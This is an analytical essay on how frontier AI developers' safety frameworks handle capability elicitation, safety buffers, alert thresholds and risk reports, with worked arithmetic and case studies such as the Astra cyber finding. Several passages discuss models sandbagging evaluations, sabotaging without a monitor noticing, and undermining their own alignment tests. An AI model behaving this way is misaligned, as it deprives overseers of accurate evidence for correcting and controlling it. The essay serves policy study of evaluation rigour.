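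Under Meta's cyber rules, a model counts as moderate or lower risk if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Suppose Meta trains a model specially for hacking, gets 70% in its best category and releases the weights. A year later, somebody reaches 80% with a new scaffold. If Meta had got that result before release, it would have provisionally rated the model high risk and held it back for harder tests. By then, Meta can still revise its report and warn defenders, but it can't add safeguards to copies on other people's computers.

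For this release, OpenAI's approach of watching and reassessing would have produced a correct finding too late. Google's wording would have helped if its evaluators had considered such a scaffold likely. A foreseeability standard with a horizon of several years would have gone further, since better scaffolds and more fine-tuning are practically certain over that time. Outsiders do enhance public models. The Cyber-Zero project, for example, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B for hacking. But evaluators can foresee that people will improve a model without knowing whether the gain will be five points or fifty.

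A forecast can estimate the gains from later elicitation, but the estimate soon becomes too uncertain to be much use. If new methods double a model's odds of success every six months, a model that starts at a 40% success rate reaches 57% after six months and 91% after two years. The doubling might well slow down, but nobody has the data to rule out either a slowdown or continued doubling. A cautious forecaster would have to include the 91% figure, so only models far below a threshold would qualify for release.

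Once a model's weights are released, safeguards can't make up for a wrong estimate of its capabilities. Anthropic noted in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that such a model might be unable to pass its tests of safeguards, because fine-tuning easily removes the protections. The same policy provided for withdrawing a deployed model and, in the extreme case, deleting its weights, but neither is possible once outsiders have copies.

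A defender of open release could answer that old models become irrelevant, since an attacker in 2029 is unlikely to enhance a 2026 model if a much better one is free to download. On this view, the horizon should end when an equally capable public model appears, which may take only months. Google already considers what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk of a release. The argument is reasonable for a developer well behind the best public models, but much weaker for one whose release would be the first to make a dangerous ability publicly available. It could also let every developer excuse its own release by assuming that others will release similar models soon.

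The developer can also delay releasing the weights. It can host the model itself for a year, retest it every six months with the newest tools, and publish the weights only if the results stay well below the threshold. OpenAI and Meta both treat the step from hosted access to public weights as a reason to reassess a model, so the delay would fit their existing procedures. Customers lose a year of free use, but the developer gets two measurements of how fast the model improves under new elicitation and has to forecast only later improvement.

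## Safety buffers and alert thresholds

Forecasts of how much later elicitation will raise a model's scores can be too low, and so can the test scores they start from. A developer can allow for both errors by acting before a model reaches the capability threshold. Suppose a score of 70% on a set of hacking tasks would put a model at the capability threshold, and the developer responds at 50%. The 50% mark is an alert threshold, and the 20 percentage points between it and the capability threshold are the safety buffer.

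According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, evaluators can turn a test's lower bound on capability into an upper bound by adding, as a buffer, a conservative estimate of the additional capability that better elicitation, and perhaps better tests, would have shown.

### What a buffer has to cover

Evaluators may elicit less from a model than a better team could have at the time. This happened in Anthropic's first-year evaluations, although the company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. A member of its stress-testing team clarified this in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 policy. He said there had been significant under-elicitation, but the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken them across.

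Outsiders may also improve the model after the test, so the buffer needs to be wider the longer the result has to hold.

The developer itself may continue training the model before the next full tests. This source of error is the easiest to limit because the developer decides how much it trains the model between tests.

Finally, the model may have been sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. A fixed safety buffer is little help here because a weak model and a very capable one that is sandbagging can both score 5%, so the true ability could be anywhere above the result.

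These errors compound. Suppose evaluators miss an improvement worth 1.5 times the training compute, outsiders later add one worth 2 times, and the developer continues training to 4 times the compute. The model would then be roughly as capable as if its training compute had increased twelvefold. A buffer sized for only one of these errors would be too small to cover all three.

### The numerical rules of 2023 and 2024

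In version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra training. The buffer was meant to keep Anthropic from ever training a model past a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic also promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

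Under the same policy's 1% rule, Anthropic placed a model in its dangerous class, ASL-3, if it had a dangerous ability either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% as much as its training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant less than $1 million of work such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, using the best techniques Anthropic knew. If $500,000 of fine-tuning would make the model dangerous, it already counted as ASL-3. This was a sensible way to account for theft of the model, since most fine-tuning costs less than 1% of a training run. But the limit depended on what the developer had spent on training, which has little to do with what a thief can afford, and the rule did not cover techniques that nobody had invented yet.

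Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, saying that specific methods can become outdated as research advances and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about "the precise buffer we should require". It replaced them with attacker matching and informal forecasts, and required only that a model be "sufficiently" far below a threshold. Some of the old reasoning remained in a footnote, which said that if a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

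Anthropic gave an honest reason, and the 6× figure probably did suggest more precision than anyone had. But not knowing how large a buffer should be justifies setting a large provisional number at least as well as it justifies setting none.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted a buffer large enough to cover the gap between tests, which would have had to be larger than 6×, but it did not give a size. The current version has no numerical testing interval and ties full assessments to external releases.

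### The arithmetic of a sixfold buffer

Let T be the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, the alarm should go off at T/6. The worst case is a model that is just under T/6 at one test. Anthropic could then train until effective compute had grown fourfold, to two thirds of T. It could then grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model reached the threshold.

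Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue while evaluators worked. If a training run uses the same amount of compute every day and reaches two thirds of T on day 60, it will reach T on day 90. That gives the evaluators 30 days, about as long as Anthropic later allowed for a full round of tests.

The calculation leaves out improvements in tools. Anthropic's measures of effective compute, such as how well a model predicts text, don't capture them. In 2024 Anthropic informally estimated that enhancements made after training were worth a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. The table starts from a model just short of triggering the alarm.

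| What happens before the next test | Combined increase | Where the model ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold training | 4× | 1.5× below the threshold |
| Fourfold training and three months of enhancements | 5.3× | 1.14× below |
| Fourfold training and six months of enhancements | 6.9× | 1.15× above |
| Fourfold training and an overlooked enhancement worth 5× | 20× | 3.3× above |

The October 2024 version of the policy lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The trade was reasonable, but by Anthropic's estimate of progress, a 6× buffer would no longer have covered the worst case. If the policy had kept a numerical buffer, it would have needed either a larger one or a shorter training interval.

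Overlooking an enhancement erodes a safety buffer far more than testing late does. If evaluators miss a gain of 5×, the low end of the range the AI Security Institute cites, a model that seemed to be 6× below the threshold is really only 1.2× below it, even before any further training. Missing a gain of 20×, the high end, would mean the model is already more than 3× above the threshold. These figures illustrate the possible scale of the error and are not estimates for any particular model.

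The buffer can also be expressed in time. Anthropic estimated that the effective scale of frontier models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, counting bigger training runs, better algorithms and later enhancements. At that rate, effective scale grows 5.9-fold in six months, so a 6× buffer was worth about half a year of progress. If progress speeds up, the same 6× buffer gives a developer less time to respond.

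All of this assumes that evaluators know which test score corresponds to T/6. In 2023 Anthropic's test of autonomous abilities had five placeholder tasks, including building a simple worm and inserting a backdoor into a language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that anyone could easily improve on a 10% success rate. Passing at least half the tasks triggered an alert, and Anthropic chose this "conservative" threshold to implement the safety buffer.

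It gave no curve relating the pass rate to effective compute, so nobody can check whether a 50% pass rate was about 6× in effective compute below the danger level. If each doubling of effective compute added 10 points to the score, a sixfold increase (about 2.6 doublings) would put the danger level near 76%. If each doubling added 20 points, the danger level would be above 100%, and the test would be too easy to show where it was.

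Using only five tasks also makes the alert threshold coarse, since the score moves in steps of 20 percentage points and reaching 50% requires passing three tasks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at every task. If the attempts are independent, it will pass at least three tasks in 77% of test rounds and fail to trigger the alert in the other 23%. More tasks and more attempts would reduce this random error, but they wouldn't establish what pass mark a 6× buffer requires.

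### Google's alert thresholds

Google now sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. An alert threshold needn't be a test score, and can also draw on expert judgement and other information. If progress is so fast that the "safety buffer is no longer adequate", Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

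The principle is right, since a buffer has to be at least as wide as the progress it is meant to cover. But Google doesn't define "adequate", and "may" leaves it free to do nothing. A marginal buffer also fits badly with an assessment with no fixed date. This mismatch matters less for an entirely new frontier model, which normally gets a full assessment before release, than for models still in training or later versions of the same model, which Google may clear with lighter tests.

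When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google first assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and then draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards, but if Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Anthropic's 2023 rule was stricter, because it required a pause in training whenever a test result reached the alert threshold and the next level's containment measures weren't ready.

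In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment. They mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. They aren't alert thresholds, but the one for weapons may work like an early warning in practice, since models will probably become able to help with smaller attacks before severe ones.

### Margins based on the burden of proof

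OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, and applies alongside its Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI promises to incorporate "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk. The one example it gives is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

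The width of such a margin depends on how uncertain the evaluators are. Suppose two teams test the same model and each gets a score of 40%, against a threshold of 65%. One team thinks better elicitation could add 30 points, so it can't rule out that the model is over the threshold. The other is confident in its scaffold, allows for only 10 points, and clears the model. The rule therefore works best when evaluators are frank about the weaknesses of their tests, and gives little protection when they are overconfident.

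OpenAI's wording also describes what the company has done, without committing it to do the same every time. Anthropic made that commitment in versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its policy, and its *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the company released both Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 with ASL-3 safeguards "as a precautionary measure".

The preset scores in OpenAI's automated tests work much like alert thresholds. A model that reaches one of these scores hasn't necessarily reached the capability threshold, and OpenAI weighs the result against other evidence, such as expert red-teaming. It then records why it considers the risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI could use this record to make the margin much more concrete, for example by writing that its conclusion holds unless somebody finds a way to raise the model's score by 15 points. Anyone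 who later tested a new scaffold would then know what gain to look for.

The "conservative upper bound" that OpenAI suggests for suspected sandbagging is better than a fixed buffer because it doesn't start from a score that the model may have deliberately lowered. OpenAI doesn't explain how to calculate the bound. One way would be to predict the score from models with similar training and results on harmless tasks. If those models score between 50% and 65% on a hacking test and the suspect model scores 10%, evaluators could assume at least 65%. The method fails if the comparison models are sandbagging too, or if the new model is better than all of them. OpenAI lists the upper bound only as a potential response, not a firm commitment.

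The EU's code of practice has more detailed requirements for what a margin should cover. Companies that sign its safety chapter must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk (such as capability gains after the assessment), the assessment itself (including under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments), and the safeguards (which somebody may get around or switch off). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary under the code, which is presumably why it refers to safety margins.

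The Code gives no number either, but developers could derive one from the past accuracy it refers to. If a developer's earlier test results were 15 points too low on average, a margin of 5 would be hard to defend. Google lists some similar factors that it could consider once a model has reached a threshold, including later capability gains and safeguard failures. At that point, the list can only affect how strong the safeguards should be, since it is too late to help Google notice that a model is approaching the threshold.

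### The Astra finding

OpenAI's announcement about Astra on August 7, 2026 is the clearest case of a developer acting because it could not rule out a capability. No earlier OpenAI model had been above the High level for cybersecurity. The night before the announcement, OpenAI reached its conclusion from preliminary results and expert assessments. It isolated its tests, paused some work, and began monitoring all agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity.

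Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on August 18 that, under the restrictions, a significant number of workloads involving Astra or cyber research were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and was holding back its largest planned run, though these steps followed both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra finding.

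OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding on September 1, which justified the caution. If it had waited for that conclusion, some of its staff would have spent more than three weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls. But one success doesn't show how often the rule gives false alarms. Astra's early results were also strong, which made this decision easier than it would be for a model with mediocre scores and doubtful elicitation.

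It is less clear whether OpenAI applied the rule in full. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. On August 7, OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter controls. It may have regarded the new controls as the specification the framework requires, or it may have thought that the halt applies only when Critical capabilities are confirmed. A developer that wants to treat "cannot rule out" as "has crossed" should decide in advance whether all the consequences of crossing the threshold apply or only some.

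The case also shows a limit of this kind of margin. OpenAI raised the alarm before it had proof, but it had already trained a model that was probably over the threshold. The sixfold buffer was meant to trigger the alarm earlier, when reaching a dangerous model would still take several times more effective compute. A developer can use both, with a compute buffer to give it time to prepare and a burden of proof to determine what it does once that time has run out.

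### Arbitrary sizes, false alarms and moved thresholds

Anthropic's only stated reason for choosing a 6× buffer was that it had to be larger than the fourfold testing interval, so critics can fairly ask why it didn't choose 20×. Engineers in other fields also use round numbers. US rules, for example, generally require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. But engineers have decades of experience with aircraft, and manufacturers can bend a wing until it breaks. Retests of old models could give AI developers similar evidence, but until they have it, any number will be partly arbitrary. Leaving the number out doesn't make the buffer less arbitrary, because developers still apply a buffer of some size in every decision, and outsiders can't see what it is.

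False alarms are a more practical problem. At the pace of 2018 to 2024, a 6× buffer makes a developer add safeguards about six months before they are needed, during which they may block legitimate users and slow down research. How many false alarms a developer should accept depends on how harmful they are compared with a missed threshold. If a miss would be 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed whenever it estimates the probability of a crossing at more than about 1%, but if a miss would be only four times as harmful, the cut-off is 20%. The phrase "cannot rule out" leaves this choice unstated, since nobody can rule anything out with certainty. Stating a probability would make the rule clearer, even though the probability would be a rough judgement.

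Developers can also make alarms less burdensome by choosing a first response that takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Google's procedure starts with an investigation. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for progressively harder tests, in which the result of a simple multiple-choice test determines whether a more thorough evaluation is necessary. For automated research, Anthropic's current policy similarly says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

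A buffer can also become an excuse for not testing. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that a buffer is better than squeezing every evaluation into the days before a release, because a developer that won't delay the release will rush the tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted a six-month testing interval for the time being, but warned that relying on a months-old test and a buffer would become uncomfortable as models grew more dangerous and progress sped up. The two positions are compatible. When a model is far below every threshold, an old result and a wide buffer are enough, as they evidently were for Anthropic's under-elicited models in 2024. Once a model is within a few months' progress of a threshold, the developer needs to test the final model as well.

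The most serious objection is that a developer can use up its buffer just by raising the alert threshold. Suppose the alert threshold is 50%, evaluators place the critical level at 70%, and a new model scores 55%. If the evaluators then find good evidence that the critical level is 85%, the developer can raise the alert threshold to 65% and keep a 20-point buffer. If the developer raises it to 65% without new evidence about the critical level, the buffer shrinks to 5 points. In both cases, the developer can truthfully report that the model is below its alert threshold.

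Google's wording favours legitimate changes, because updates are supposed to keep the buffer appropriate. But the framework doesn't require Google to publish the old threshold, the new one or the reason for the change. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could replace an overly cautious test only after confirming that the model was not close to the dangerous level. It also had to update the public policy, with board approval, before resuming training. A year later Anthropic dropped the board's advance approval of tests as impractical, because its most accurate tests changed too often. A SaferAI representative, quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that the new approach made it easier to shift the goalposts as models improved.

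That discussion also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a threshold has moved. A 2024 report on Claude 3 Opus described the 50% pass mark on the five autonomy tasks as a "yellow line", beyond which Anthropic could no longer rule out the dangerous ability itself, the "red line". A critic accused Anthropic of reducing a real threshold to a warning, then withdrew the charge after others explained the terms. One of them concluded that Anthropic had either used a poor warning test or come to think its tasks were too easy, without mentioning this in the report, but had not clearly changed its policy.

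A developer could avoid such disputes by keeping a dated log of each alert threshold, the estimated position of the capability threshold and the distance between them, and by having someone outside the evaluation team approve any change that shrinks this distance. The board would not need to approve every test. If the exact scores would help attackers, the developer could show the log to an external reviewer and publish only the direction of each threshold change and the reason for it.

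## Frameworks with no fixed elicitation standard

Attacker matching, best available effort and safety buffers each set a target for elicitation. A developer can instead leave the level of effort open and promise to publish its reasoning. It tests the model however it thinks best and argues in a report that the risk is acceptable, and readers judge whether the tests support the argument. Anthropic has taken this approach since February 2026.

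The approach depends heavily on what the report discloses. If a developer writes only that its model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks and is therefore safe to release, readers can't tell whether a better team would have got 60%. If the developer adds that the score was 30% at 50 million tokens per attempt and 31% at 100 million, that evaluators tried two scaffolds, and that experts found no fixable errors in the failed runs, readers can see that more tokens would probably add little and can ask about untried methods, such as fine-tuning.

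METR counted Anthropic among seven developers with a commitment on elicitation, based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since replaced that commitment with a duty to publish.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks of all its important models together. The current version, 3.4, has no elicitation clause. The closest it comes is a promise that, for Risk Reports, Anthropic will "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and into sharing what it finds.

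This wording at least directs the effort towards finding danger, which gives evaluators a reason to keep trying after a failed attempt. But "significant" could mean a week's work or a year's. Capability evaluations are only an example of that effort, so Anthropic could put much of it into something else, such as studying how its staff use the model.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers | "Significant effort" |
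| Model tested | Must include versions without safety training that could hide an ability | Not specified |
| Timing | Full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of new methods | A report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable or riskier models |
| Later elicitation | Informal forecasts | Plans for monitoring the risk |
| If Anthropic can't rule out a threshold | Act as though the model has crossed it | Discuss whether it believes the model has crossed it |
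| Publication | Key information about evaluations and deployment | Evaluation results, reasoning and an overall assessment of risk |
| Outsiders' role | Expert input | Public review in defined cases |

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish more about its conclusions but gives it more freedom in how it reaches them. Anthropic must track and report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described in a Risk Report. It makes no such commitment about its evaluation methods, so it could halve the inference budget between two reports without having to point out the change.

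Anthropic explained the rewrite in February. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, because models clearly approached them but tests couldn't settle whether the models had crossed them. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

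Anthropic also argued that if it paused while competitors went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It thought that some safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible without collective action, and it saw little prospect of help from a government more interested in competitiveness than in regulation.

These are much weaker reasons for giving up an elicitation standard than for giving up fixed thresholds tied to fixed safeguards. Anthropic can test its models thoroughly whatever its competitors do. Elicitation effort matters most when a model fails a test, but the ambiguity in biology arose mainly because the models did well. Once a model has passed, the argument is about whether the test resembles making a weapon.

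Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention elicitation. Its changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the same explanation, so it doesn't explain the change to elicitation either. In 2024, by contrast, the changelog gave a specific reason for dropping the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment.

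None of the four revisions since version 3.0 added a level of elicitation effort. The revisions reworked the threshold for automated research, changed which models the reports cover, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews.

### The February and August reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report together with version 3.0. The report focused on Claude Opus 4.6 and rated the risks in its four categories as low or very low. Its argument about sabotage has four main claims, two of which are about limits on the model's capabilities. One is that Opus 4.6 can't undermine the tests of its own alignment. The other is that it has limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace or to carry out long software tasks. Both claims depend on how well testing elicited the model's capabilities.

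The report discusses whether sandbagging could distort its findings, but has no heading for elicitation, scaffolds or inference budgets. An earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025), had a heading "Comments on Elicitation" under its results from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether models can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. The February report may cover elicitation under other headings, and it draws heavily on the system cards that Anthropic publishes with each model. But a reader who wants to know how hard Anthropic tried to elicit its models' capabilities has to piece the answer together from several documents.

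The section on automated research had a more serious weakness. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. Anthropic's tests had largely become too easy for the models, so the case rested on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's wording mentioned "modest scaffolding or tooling improvements", so Anthropic was relying on its staff to imagine how much a better scaffold would help, rather than building one and measuring the gain.

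People who use a model every day may be good at judging whether it has crossed the threshold, but nobody can rerun their judgments, and 16 people is a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's employees thought the model was over the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them 19% of the time. The respondents also work for the company whose model they were judging.

METR had non-public material as well as the report, so readers with only the public version would probably have found it even harder to judge whether the testing was sufficient. The review had an effect. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review on May 8, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. By then the report had been public for more than ten weeks.

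The second report, which was 186 pages long, came out in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The report also discussed an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release and that was apparently more powerful than any it had released. System cards come out with new releases, so they could easily have omitted this model.

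According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic also acknowledged that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer captured increases in ability. This made it less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a better scaffold can't raise the score much, and even a full account of the scaffold and budget won't help a reader judge what the model could do on harder work. More of the conclusion then depends on the company's own judgement.

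Redactions also limit what readers can check. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic described specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic could justify withholding elicitation details similarly. Its policy permits redactions that protect trade secrets or prevent harm, and a private hacking scaffold would qualify on both grounds. Anthropic would have to disclose that it had removed something, but readers would still not know whether the evaluators had used the company's best tools.

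### When outsiders review a report

Under version 3.4, Anthropic gives external reviewers a report with only legally necessary redactions, so they can see material withheld from the public version. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report has enough information, how rigorous its reasoning is, and whether the public version's redactions were justified. Anthropic wants reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead and whose income doesn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. A reviewer who thought the elicitation was too weak could publish that opinion, but not confidential details.

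Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report on a "highly capable" model is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

The second trigger is a poor safeguard against under-elicitation. If weak tests make a model look less capable than it is, Anthropic may not classify it as highly capable, and the model could then miss the review that might have exposed the weak tests. A report that openly describes a weak test wouldn't trigger a review either, because the rule is about missing information.

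So far Anthropic has gone further than its rules require. In February it said its current models did not yet need external review but that it was already running pilots. By then METR had received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had published two weeks before the rewrite. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3, and METR (2026) reviewed that too.

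Voluntary reviews can stop at any time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should at least request one next time.

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its policy. The review focuses on procedure, so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time but probably would not judge whether the effort behind it was "significant".

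### California, New York and the EU

According to the California Legislature's (2025) summary, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

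New York's RAISE Act has substantially identical text, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Under both laws, developers must also report on internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but they have a lot of discretion over what the reports contain. A developer must describe how it assesses capabilities, but neither law sets a level of elicitation effort, so it doesn't have to use a good scaffold, a large budget or a model that seldom refuses.

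SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that promises the best available elicitation can therefore break the law by doing less, a risk it could avoid by promising nothing specific. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep elicitation clauses vague or leave them out.

Even a clear clause would be hard to enforce. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Poor elicitation leaves few traces outside the company, so a whistleblower would probably have to come from the evaluation team.

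Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic says the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for evaluating models. Anthropic does not specify in the announcement how much elicitation these evaluations involve.

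Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so California could presumably enforce what the compliance framework promises about evaluations, but not the policy's promise of "significant effort". The two documents also cover different risks. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewritten policy dropped references to cyber operations, which the old version had kept under active assessment without a formal threshold. Inference budgets have made the most difference to measured capability in cyberattacks, so a cyber elicitation clause would now fit more naturally in the compliance framework than in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

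Anthropic removed the elicitation clause from its own policy, but it must still meet an explicit elicitation standard in the EU because it has signed the code of practice.

### Flexibility against accountability

In 2024, Anthropic argued for flexibility on the grounds that specific methods go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum similarly calls its overview of assessment methods a snapshot, because the science is advancing fast. The token caps of 2025, for example, soon became too small for cyber tasks. Anthropic's argument works well against writing a number into a policy that nobody will revise for two years. It is weak against attacker matching, which prescribes no particular budget, and against the EU's "state of the art" standard, which changes as the field does.

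A developer that argues its case can also deal with situations that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. In its first-year review, Anthropic had to list as a shortfall that it had finished a round of tests three days late, even though the delay had improved the tests by giving its teams time to work on elicitation. In a Risk Report, Anthropic could have briefly justified the delay.

A more interesting defence is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund cite this as one of Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite. Weak elicitation is an easy way to avoid such a declaration, and evaluators should face less pressure if the result has fewer consequences for the company. But the same change means that a thorough test could find a dangerous ability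 without the developer adding safeguards, and the finding would then help only if someone else acted on it.

Critics can reply that a vague promise is almost impossible to break. In the first-year review, Anthropic counted it as a failure to meet its policy's requirements that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. Under version 3.4, the same omission would break no specific rule, and Anthropic might not think to mention it.

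Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably after studying it, partly because they preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also made the final decision under version 2, but that version gave employees who disagreed a written standard to cite.

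The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's elicitation in practice, but in July 2026 it criticized companies' safety frameworks for weak enforcement and, in some cases, a lack of truly independent audits. These judgements are compatible because a team can do excellent work without a written standard. Without one, however, there is less to hold the next team, or the same team under a tighter deadline, to the same level.

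Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic went further, calling transparency alone insufficient for advanced AI. It discussed federal functions that included testing for catastrophic risks and licensing evaluators. No such system exists in the United States yet, so the quality of outside review depends largely on whom Anthropic invites.

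A developer could keep its freedom over methods and still commit to disclosing in every report which version of the model it tested, what scaffold it used, how many tokens and attempts it allowed, and whether the score was still rising when it stopped. Such a list would go out of date slowly, and leaving out an item would be an obvious breach. METR's example framework combines state-of-the-art elicitation with requirements for reproducibility and with open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a written standard can leave room for evaluators' judgement.

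## Whether the standards reach internal scaffolds and budgets

A developer's own staff can usually work with a new model before anyone else, often with tools and budgets that no customer has. A safety framework covers this use fully only if it requires evaluators to test models that stay inside the company and to use scaffolds and inference budgets like the ones the staff use. If it requires only the testing, evaluators could give an internal model a simple loop and 50 million tokens, conclude that it can't complete a long hacking or research project, and then hand it to colleagues who run dozens of copies of it for a week and a half.

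### The Fermat run

Anthropic worked at about that scale in August 2026, when its agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic's technical report, the run began early on August 7 and ended with a complete proof on August 17. The August version of the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that the effort took dozens of agents and roughly 6 billion output tokens, with direction from a researcher. The agents used an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

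Six billion tokens is 120 times the limit for one attempt in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The true ratio may be higher, because the Fermat figure excludes the tokens the agents read.

Some internal projects are smaller. Anthropic reports that an unreleased research version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis with only 31 million output tokens. An evaluator could afford that run, but might easily have stopped it too soon, because the first 650 ideas the model tried all failed. A staff member who isn't a mathematician then told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents.

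The Fermat run's success also depended on the scaffold. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics. Its graph links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so an agent can see which unproved statements are ready to work on. Evaluators who had tested the model only in the earlier set-up would have reported that it couldn't complete the task.

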